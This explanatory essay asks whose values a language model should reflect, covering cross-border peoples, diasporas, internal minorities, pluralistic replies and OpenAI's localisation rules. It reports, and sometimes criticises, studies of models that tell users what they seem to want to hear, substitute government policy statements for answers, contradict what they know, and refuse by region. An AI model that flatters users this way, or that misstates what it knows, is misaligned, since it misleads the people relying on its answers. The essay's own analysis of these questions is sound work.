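Splitting a country's sample into groups can't help with a people whose territory crosses several countries. Suppose 20 million people are spread equally across four countries of 50 million each. They would be only 10% of each country's population, so the majority would outvote them in all four, although they would outnumber the Swedes about two to one. The World Values Survey has an entry for Macao but none for the Kurds, who live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria.

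*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) tested how models describe nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, including the Jingpo or Kachin, the Hani or Akha, the Wa and the Lahu. Many of these communities are older than the border. In the 1950s, the Chinese government sorted its population into what became 56 official ethnic groups, or *minzu*. The same people may have a different name in the neighbouring country, or no official status there.

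For each people, the researchers compiled a reference card from published research and wrote 11 open-ended questions about its history, culture and identity. They put these questions to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in English and Chinese and collected 396 answers. In separate conversations, they asked a yes-or-no question about the cross-border fact behind each open-ended question. In one case, a model's yes-or-no answer confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but its open-ended answer denied any cross-border connection.

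Sun and colleagues call it identity ossification when a model reduces a cross-border identity to membership of a single nation state. They used a language model to check answers about nine peoples for five forms of it, such as describing a people mainly as a Chinese minority or replacing the answer with statements about government policy on minorities. It found at least one form in 32.8% of the answers. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6% for DeepSeek in Chinese. Both models did worse in Chinese, and only DeepSeek replaced answers with statements about government policy, in 14 cases. The rate ranged from 14% for the Jingpo (Kachin) to 48% for the Dulong (Rawang).

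A model might leave out the cross-border link because it doesn't know about it. To test this explanation, the researchers scored every long answer on a scale from 4 to 12 for how well it represented the people as a whole. The average was 8.50 when the model had answered the matching factual question correctly and 8.35 when it hadn't, a difference well within chance. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also showed no clear relationship between factual knowledge and score. A quiz on cross-border facts would therefore be a poor test of whether a model describes a people as belonging to a single nation.

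The factual questions are an imperfect test of knowledge, since a model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly. When the researchers repeated each question three times, DeepSeek gave the same answer every time for only 71.7% of the questions in Chinese. Ethnology-trained members of the nine communities scored a sample of 144 long answers, and their scores agreed fairly well with those the language model gave. But both used reference cards compiled by the study's lead author, so any bias in the cards could affect both sets of scores.

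The language effect may also reflect ordinary usage. All nine peoples are official *minzu*, and a Chinese speaker who asks about one by its official name may well mean the group within China. That can't justify all the single-nation answers, because five of the 11 questions were about links across the border or belonging on both sides. Sun and colleagues suggest repeating the test with the Kurds, the Sami or the Rohingya, which would show whether the pattern depends on China's system of classification.

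A model might also treat a people's rights differently because they lack a state. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models whether members of 205 national and stateless groups should have particular human rights, such as the right to return to their country. They recorded whether each answer affirmed the right and whether it hedged by bringing in an opposing view. In four of the models, both depended significantly on which group the question named. Statelessness had some influence, but less than the group's identity. An average over all stateless peoples could therefore hide the ones that a model treats worst. The researchers also hold that human rights belong equally to everyone, so they would not accept a national survey as a reason to hedge.

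### Where a diaspora belongs

*Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, 2012) found that the basic social values of Muslim migrants in Western countries were on average roughly midway between those of people in the country they left and those of people in the country where they now live. *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal, 2011) found that immigrants in Europe tended to favour redistribution more if people in their country of birth did, and that much of this difference persisted among their children.

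When a diaspora's average position is midway between two countries, neither country is a good target for a model. Suppose that 20% of people in the country of origin say yes to a question, 80% in the country of residence do, and 50% of the diaspora do. The modal answer from either country agrees with half the diaspora, no better than a coin toss. The 50% figure also doesn't show whether most migrants have mixed feelings or half of them have adopted the local view.

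Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied how people judge unsafe or offensive content in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Out of 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and some geographical information. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map, where possible by country of birth or longest residence instead of current residence, because recent immigrants may not have had time to adapt. Experiments on three of the datasets supported this choice.

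The 636 raters in one of those datasets all lived in Britain or the United States but came from at least ten countries, and residence alone would have hidden most of that variety. Cultural zone improved predictions beyond age, gender and ethnicity in six of the eight datasets, but zone alone explained only about 5% of the differences between raters on average. Birthplace may be a better guide than residence to what one person thinks, but still a poor one. The raters' judgements concerned harmful content, so they may not carry over to values such as trust or religious belief.

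A chatbot usually has no information about where a user was born or how long they have lived abroad. It may have only the language of the message and perhaps a rough location. AlKhamissi and colleagues assumed that a language can stand for its dominant culture, but conceded that for French this favours France over Senegal, and that Egyptians sometimes write online in English. In their test, switching from English to Arabic raised GPT-3.5's soft score for Egypt from 47.1 to 50.2, but lowered the score of LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained mostly on English text, from 48.0 to 44.7.

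Newer models don't respond consistently to language either. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that changing the language generally had no statistically significant effect on the values in American and Chinese models' answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied the language and the user's stated country separately. With the country held constant, writing in the local language made Claude's answers less individualistic and Gemini's more so. Another model responded to the stated country whatever the language, which the study describes as a form of sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear).

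Even a model that responded consistently to language could learn little about a user's opinions from it. In the country with groups of 90% and 10%, suppose that 60% of the people who write to a chatbot in the smaller group's language belong to that group, and the rest belong to the larger one. The share of these users who say yes is:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

The best guess about such a user is therefore "no", but it is right only 56% of the time, even though 80% of the smaller group would answer "no". The model cannot distinguish members of the smaller group who write in the national language from everyone else, so it will guess "yes" for them.

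The language of a message is good evidence of the language the user wants in reply, and the user's location is good evidence of which traffic laws apply. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks about the speed limit probably needs the German rule in Turkish. If the same person asks how to behave at a wedding, the answer depends on whose wedding it is, and asking is much more reliable than guessing from the language. Neither language nor location justifies assuming what the user thinks about religion or divorce.

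### Every subgroup has its own minorities

Another problem with giving each group its own target is that every group contains people who disagree with it. Writing about legal rights in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994), the philosopher Leslie Green argued that minorities contain minorities of their own, who can be especially vulnerable because they are weak both in the wider society and in their own community. Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), argued that rights for cultural groups can strengthen men's control over women, particularly when older men speak for the group. In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), Seyla Benhabib rejected the idea of cultures as clearly bounded wholes, because their members constantly dispute what the culture is.

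The example with groups of 90% and 10% shows what this means for a model. There are four kinds of people in that country, and the table gives the chance that the model agrees with each:

| Target | Larger group, yes (72% of people) | Larger group, no (18%) | Smaller group, no (8%) | Smaller group, yes (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation's modal answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 74% |
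| Each group's modal answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Draw from nation's spread | 74% | 26% | 26% | 74% | 62% |
| Draw from each group's spread | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 68% |

Giving each group its own most common answer instead of the nation's raises average agreement from 74% to 80%. But the 2% of the population who belong to the smaller group and say yes go from complete agreement with the model to none. The model now gives them their community's majority view, which may be the view they are trying to escape. Dissenters in the larger group gain nothing.

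The objection shows that no division of the country makes a modal target fair to everyone in a group whose members disagree. Dividing the country can still be worthwhile, since four times as many people gain as lose. Matching the spread of opinion in each group still gives dissenters some representation, but the chance that the model's answer matches theirs falls from 74% to 20% when it draws from their group's spread instead of the national one.

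A developer who starts dividing a population therefore has to decide where to stop. One option is to use the groups that the government or the survey already recognises, such as China's *minzu* or Singapore's Chinese, Malays and Indians. Data on these groups already exist, but officials drew the lines between them, so the choice is less neutral than it looks, and any unrecognised group is left out. Wightman and colleagues add that people who share a minority view may be connected in a way that none of the usual categories captures.

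Using sample size to decide when to stop dividing a population into groups leaves little to the developer's judgement, but the limit comes quickly. The Singapore study's two sexes, six age bands, three ethnic groups and seven religious categories would make 252 combinations if it used all four characteristics at once, with an average of eight respondents in each. The limit also depends on whether someone paid for extra interviews, as Pew did for Muslims in India, which has nothing to do with whether a group has a distinct culture.

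It seems better to divide people only on questions where the division changes the answer. In Singapore, this would mean a shared target for the 49 questions on which the groups had the same modal answer, and separate targets for many questions about religion. The drawback is that the division depends on how researchers measure difference. Two groups can share a modal answer even if the proportion of people who give it differs widely between them, and groups that agree on the whole questionnaire may still differ on matters it didn't cover.

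Benhabib's view suggests a different solution, which is to let people say which groups they belong to. This respects a person who has left a religion or who belongs to two peoples. But it works only if users are willing to disclose this information, which would be risky for some. Knowing how someone identifies also doesn't tell the model what they believe. If a user mentions being Malay and the model then assumes they hold majority Malay opinions, it is using their disclosure to stereotype them.

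Dividing people into finer groups can make such stereotypes more convincing. A claim about "Singaporeans" is obviously rough, but a claim about Indian Muslims sounds like local knowledge, even if it is based on 36 people. Tan and colleagues warn that training a model to name each group's most common answer could reinforce the belief that group membership determines what a person thinks.

Personalisation appeals partly because an individual, unlike a group, contains no minority whose views could be silenced. But a model needs a good deal of information about a person to match that person's views. A user who is new to a country may also want to know what other people there expect, which nobody can work out from the user's own opinions alone.

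## Which target fits which use

Looking for a single correct target may be a mistake, because people can use language models for different purposes. Someone who has just moved to the UK might ask a chatbot what people there think about gambling. Someone else might want its help deciding whether it would be wrong to take a job in a betting shop.

### One question, four jobs

In the Pew figures, 35% of people in the UK call gambling morally unacceptable, 34% call it acceptable and 29% say it is not a moral issue. Two more users could raise the same question. A market researcher has a model fill in a questionnaire as 1,000 British adults would, and the owner of a football forum has it decide whether members' betting tips can stay up. The results depend heavily on the target:

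| Job | Most common answer every time | Random draw from the spread | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate 1,000 adults | 1,000 say "unacceptable" | About 350 say "unacceptable", 340 "acceptable" and 290 "not a moral issue" | No individual answers |
| Tell the newcomer what people think | "They think it is unacceptable" | Different claims in different conversations | An accurate summary |
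| Advise the job-seeker | "It would be wrong" | "Wrong" to some users, "fine" to others | How many people object, but no advice |
| Moderate betting tips | Removes them all | Removes about 35%, by chance | No decision |

Only the random draw is useful to the market researcher, but it is enough for only one question at a time. To find out whether people who object to gambling also object to alcohol, the researcher needs a model that matches the joint distribution of answers.

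The newcomer needs the percentages. The most common answer would mislead them, since it leads by a single point and most people don't condemn gambling. A random draw would be worse, because it would also give different users different answers. Even the percentages may not be enough for a newcomer who wonders whether to mention a winning bet at work, because that depends on shared norms as well as private opinions.

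None of these targets suits the job-seeker. The most common answer would match the views of 35% of British users and a random draw would match about 32%, but someone who asks for advice may not have a settled view to match. A useful reply would explain that some customers will lose money they need, but that the work is legal and adults can choose how to spend their wages. It would also consider whether the job-seeker has had a gambling problem or belongs to a religion that forbids betting. National opinion matters only if the job-seeker cares what others will think of them.

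The forum owner needs one rule for everyone. If the model removed posts in proportion to opinion, it would treat two identical posts differently a little under half the time. If it followed the most common answer, it would remove every post, although most people don't condemn gambling. Merging the two permissive answers would reverse that decision. But Pew didn't ask about betting tips, and people can think gambling is wrong and still want adults to be free to discuss it, so even a 90% majority against gambling wouldn't settle what the forum should do. Removing a post also needs a stronger justification than giving advice, because a member can't ignore a deletion the way the job-seeker can ignore bad advice. It seems best for the owner to choose the rule, perhaps after asking the members, and for the model only to apply it consistently.

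In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) makes a similar argument about how much a model's output should vary. Variation is an error when the goal is factual accuracy but useful when a user wants ideas. If the goal is fair representation, too little variation is a problem, because a model that always describes the majority leaves everyone else out. If the goal is safety, the model should behave the same way however someone phrases a request. A single task can have several of these goals. The reply to the newcomer has to represent a divided public, but the percentages in it are facts and shouldn't change between conversations.

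Users don't say which use they have in mind. Either the newcomer or the job-seeker could ask "Is gambling wrong in the UK?", so a developer still has to choose a default. A sensible default would be for the model to say how opinion divides and then ask whether the user is making a decision.

The argument also applies better to a model's outputs than to what it has learned. A model that has learned the joint distribution can simulate a sample, give the percentages or give the most common answer, whereas one that has learned only the most common answer can give only that. A developer could therefore aim for a model that learns one body of information and uses it in several ways. That information would have to include people's reasons and expectations as well as their opinions.

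A model that matches a culture well in one task may match it less well in another. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) gave GPT-4o 72 two-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA and told it to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It either picked an option, reasoned before picking one, or wrote something longer, such as an editorial or a social media post. Another model judged which side the longer texts took. The match with China was 0.60 when the model just picked an option, 0.68 when it reasoned first and 0.65 when it wrote at length. The three formats ranked in the same order for the other countries, but the differences were small and the confidence intervals overlapped.

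The clearer difference was in how often the model took a side. When it picked an option, under 2% of its answers were unclassifiable, compared with between 29% and 40% of its longer texts. Bravansky and colleagues left the unclassifiable texts out of the scores, so the score for longer writing covers only texts that took a recognisable side.

### From "people here believe it" to "the model should say it"

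Reporting that most Nigerians call homosexuality unacceptable is different from telling a Nigerian user that it is unacceptable. Many discussions of cultural alignment move from the first to the second without an argument. Written out, the argument might run:

- Most people in a country believe X.
- A people has the right to decide which values it lives by.
- A model is more useful to people if it shares their values.
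- A model that doesn't say X will impose foreign values instead.
- Therefore, the model should say X to people there.

The premise about self-determination is clearly persuasive in countries that outsiders used to rule. But a people makes collective decisions through elections, parliaments and courts, and survey respondents are not voting on how chatbots should behave. The 35% of British people who call gambling unacceptable haven't asked for chatbots to tell others that it is. Self-determination also includes the freedom to change one's mind, and a model that repeats answers from a survey several years old could make that harder.

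It is also unclear who speaks for the country. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, the news site Semafor quoted a person involved in a planned Emirati version of ChatGPT as saying that it should "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". This is a single unnamed source, but it shows that "local values" can mean the government's values. Developers could build such a model without surveying residents, whose answers might contradict the model's.

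Usefulness is a good reason to follow local views on matters of convention. Eating with the right hand is polite in India because people expect it, so a guest who asks which hand to use needs the local answer. But popular opinion doesn't justify most moral beliefs. If 60% of a country thought that red-haired people were dishonest, that would be a fact about the country but no evidence that red-haired people are dishonest.

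A relativist would deny this, arguing that calling something wrong in a country means that it breaks that country's moral code. But then anyone who wants to reform the code is mistaken by definition until they succeed. It can also be hard to tell what the code is. Most young Saudi men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many others did, so a relativist would have to say whether the moral code was what these men believed or what they thought others believed.

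Evidence supports the concern about foreign values. Models given no instructions about culture tend to answer like people in Western countries, so a developer who does nothing is not neutral. But a model can avoid imposing foreign values without giving the local majority's answer. It can report what people think, give the reasons on each side, or ask what the user wants to know. If imposing values is wrong, that also counts against giving the majority's answer, because doing so would impose it on people in the country who disagree.

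Matching the local majority can also harm people. A gay Nigerian who asks a model whether there is something wrong with him already knows what most people around him believe. Giving him the majority's answer would match the views of 96% of the population, but it would probably hurt him.

### What the localist and the universalist can say in reply

A localist, who thinks that models should follow local values, can concede the Nigerian case and still have a strong position, because someone can reject some local beliefs and still think that outsiders should interfere only to prevent serious harm. Most of the questions people disagree about fall below that threshold, including how much children owe their parents, how modestly to dress and whether to drink. On these questions, the localist can object that a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, would at present choose the universal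 values.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar worry about its own role. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The localist can add that American users get a model whose assumptions resemble theirs without asking, while Nigerian or Pakistani users have to explain or argue for theirs.

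A universalist, who thinks that the same moral principles apply everywhere, can reply that the gay Nigerian is as local as his critics. When people in a society disagree, "respecting local values" means taking one local side, usually the larger or more powerful one. Universal principles also don't require identical behaviour. Guests who follow the principle of being considerate use the right hand in India and may do something else in another country. Companies also make a moral decision when they defer to majorities, so deferring doesn't free them of responsibility. They can publish their rules and reasons so that others can challenge them.

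Universalists and localists can both accept that a model should report local opinion accurately, follow local conventions and protect people from serious harm. They still disagree about requests for a moral verdict and about rules that bind everyone in a shared space. The universalist has the better case on verdicts, because majority support doesn't make a judgement about the user true. The localist has the better case on rules, provided that the people subject to a rule had a fair say in it and that it doesn't violate anyone's basic rights. For example, a forum in one country can reasonably ban betting tips that a forum in another allows.

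### Giving all the reasonable answers

Under Overton pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, a model's reply to a moral question should cover all the reasonable answers without choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public treats as acceptable at a given time. For the job-seeker, such a reply would explain why some people think gambling is wrong, some accept it and some don't see a moral issue. This is more useful than any single answer, because the reasons can help the job-seeker decide. Such a reply doesn't help the forum owner, who has to either delete a post or leave it up.

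The danger is false balance, which means treating views equally when they don't deserve it. In Indonesia, where 92% of people call affairs unacceptable, a reply with one paragraph for affairs and one against would badly mislead a newcomer about local opinion. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. But a popular view can have poor evidence behind it, so a reply that states only its popularity could make it look stronger than it is.

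Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. One method they propose is to survey a population and keep the answers above a minimum level of support. Developers may add restrictions, for example on safety grounds.

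If a view needs at least 5% support to count as reasonable, a survey of Nigerians would leave only one view of homosexuality, because at most 4% gave any answer other than "unacceptable". A survey of Americans would leave all three answers. A developer who uses Overton pluralism therefore still has to choose a reference population, and choosing the local one can exclude the views of the people the method was supposed to include. Judging reasonableness by evidence and argument instead would bring the missing views back, but the developer would then have to decide which arguments are good enough.

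Steerable pluralism leaves more of the choice to the user, who names the perspective. A Muslim job-seeker could ask how Islamic scholars regard work in a betting shop, and a philosophy student could ask what a utilitarian would say. This works best when the perspective implies a fairly definite answer. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people in a population may disagree, so steering a model towards "British" values leaves open whether it should match the majority answer or the spread of opinion. They also warn that broad perspectives can lead to stereotypes, and that developers have to decide which perspectives to refuse, such as those that promote hatred.

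### Training a model to cover more views

Some older chatbots moved towards Overton pluralism without being asked to. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial questions to versions of Llama 2, five times each. The base version mostly answered yes or no, in replies averaging 37 words. The chat version's replies averaged 412 words and much more often presented both sides, though two sides may not cover all the reasonable views. Its answers to repeated questions were also more alike. Training had reduced the variety between replies but increased it within each one, so a test that measures only differences between replies would miss the second change.

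Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover more views. They started with a dataset of 218,000 social situations, each with several machine-written moral perspectives that people had reviewed. They removed duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until each situation had at least five. They also trained a program to recognise when two sentences express the same perspective, and allowed each sentence in a reply to match only one of the situation's perspectives.

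During training, the model wrote several replies to each situation and learned to favour those with higher rewards. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward had two parts:

coverage = listed perspectives that the reply matches / all listed perspectives

uniqueness = distinct perspectives in the reply / all perspectives in the reply

On a separate test, the coverage scores rose substantially:

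| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for several views | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |

The trained models didn't need a prompt that asked for several views. Fu and colleagues report that the larger one also beat GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, by 37.4% in relative accuracy. The larger model's coverage score fell from 54.6 on situations with five listed perspectives to 42.3 on those with ten.

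These results show that training can make a small model mention many more views. They are weaker evidence that it learned which views people hold, because machines generated much of the list. Requiring at least five perspectives also adds at least three to any question that has only two serious positions.

The reward may encourage false balance. It counts every listed perspective equally, whether 60% of people hold it or 2% do, and it doesn't penalise a model for adding an unreasonable view. For example, a reply might give four perspectives, two of which say the same thing, and match three of the five on the list. Its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4. If the model adds an unreasonable fifth view that isn't on the list, coverage stays the same and uniqueness rises to 4/5, so the reward goes up. A developer could fix this by weighting each perspective by its support and deducting points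 for views outside the window, but would first need the survey data and a definition of "reasonable".

### What people say they want

There is little evidence so far on whether users would prefer such replies to their country's majority view. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a global survey. Between September 2024 and January 2025, Google researchers asked 5,629 people in 13 countries what their culture means to them and how AI should depict it.

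One question was whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools:

| Country | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon (56 respondents) | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| UAE | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% |
| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% |

The people who said yes mentioned religion most often, including prayers, sacred texts and rituals. Others named slavery, massacres or Hitler, or objected to fake images of people. Van Liemt and colleagues call the result a significant global consensus that some cultural matters should stay out of AI's reach. That overstates the result, because "yes" was not the majority answer in any of the 13 countries.

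They also suggest adjusting how readily a model refuses based on the user's region. In Mexico, that could mean withholding something from everyone because 23% of people object to AI depicting some part of their culture, though they may object to different parts. Their other proposal seems better. It would separate the few things a community wants AI never to depict from the many it wants AI to depict accurately.

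Respondents regarded inaccurate output as more harmful than no output, whether or not they were familiar with the technology. This gives some support to the idea that users want information rather than their own views repeated back to them, and it counts against a model that guesses what "people like you" believe. But the survey was about depicting a culture, and the team didn't ask whether a chatbot answering a moral question should give the majority's opinion, list several views or decline to answer. They did ask whether a model that is unsure how to depict something should add a disclaimer, offer several versions or decline, but the published results don't include the answers.

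The survey also offers evidence on whether nations are a good proxy for culture. When respondents chose the three parts of their identity that matter most to their culture, 48% included religion or tradition and 36% included nationality. France was the only country where nationality came out ahead. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality. "Religion or tradition" is so broad that many people were bound to choose it, but that doesn't easily explain the Nigerian result.

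The samples are a weakness. Van Liemt and colleagues describe them as nationally representative, but every Nigerian respondent in their table is under 35. The survey was also online, so it would have missed people who rarely use the internet.

*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) uses this kind of evidence as a target, judging how models represent the cultures of nine countries by what people there say, in their own words, matters most in their culture. This target would suit a model that writes a school text about Brazil or draws an Indonesian wedding, but it wouldn't help the job-seeker or the forum owner decide what to do.

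### Fitting the reply to the person

Personalisation adapts a model's replies to an individual, using what that person has said or chosen before. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that most users have little influence over how developers build these systems, but that stored preferences and further training on users' own data give them some control. Personalisation fits self-determination better than a national target does, because the individual decides rather than the country's majority.

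Extreme personalisation, though, shows that agreeing with as many people as possible can't be what makes a model's answer to a moral question good. A model that gave the most common British answer on gambling would agree with 35% of people. One that worked out each user's opinion and repeated it would agree with all of them, but they would learn nothing from it. Dhingra treats this as a distinct failure, in which a model just agrees with the person instead of adapting to them.

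A better approach is to separate the parts of a reply that should depend on the user from those that shouldn't. The job-seeker's debts, faith and other job offers should affect which considerations the model raises, and their taste should affect the reply's tone. The model should give every user the same figure for the percentage of British people who object to gambling. If a user says that gambling is harmless and wants help defending that view in a debate, the model can help without falsely claiming that most people agree.

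### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI draws a similar line in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. It ranks instructions by authority. Some rules bind everyone, but context can override the lowest-ranked ones, called guidelines. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation and personalisation may not override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI describes the document as a statement of intent and concedes that its models don't yet follow it fully.

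OpenAI has a commercial reason to spell this out. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that includes offering governments customised versions of ChatGPT for their citizens. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called the extent of this customisation one of the big questions for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published in February, partly answers the question by allowing localisation to change language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, and it must also identify anything added. OpenAI was then testing a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. It updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but the summary of changes in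 its *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention localisation.

The rule settles the newcomer's case, because the percentages are facts and a British ChatGPT therefore can't claim that most people condemn gambling. The job-seeker's case is less clear. OpenAI also says that localised AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", and a sentence such as "gambling is wrong" is neither a matter of tone nor plainly a matter of fact. Read strictly, the rule forbids adding a local moral verdict because that changes the substance of the reply. Read leniently, it protects only facts.

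The exception for legal compliance could matter more. If a country bans favourable discussion of homosexuality, ChatGPT could omit it there, provided that it told users so. The notice would keep users from being misled, but they still wouldn't get the omitted content. If the Emirati version promoted the monarchy's political line where no law required it, that would seem to break OpenAI's rule on balance.

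OpenAI's limits on localisation bind only its own consumer products. Companies and governments that build assistants on its models must obey its usage policies and its bans on uses such as persecution and mass surveillance, but OpenAI only encourages them to follow the localisation limits. A ministry that wanted an assistant to give the majority's moral views, or the ministry's own, would therefore have more freedom if it built one on OpenAI's models than if it asked OpenAI for a national ChatGPT.
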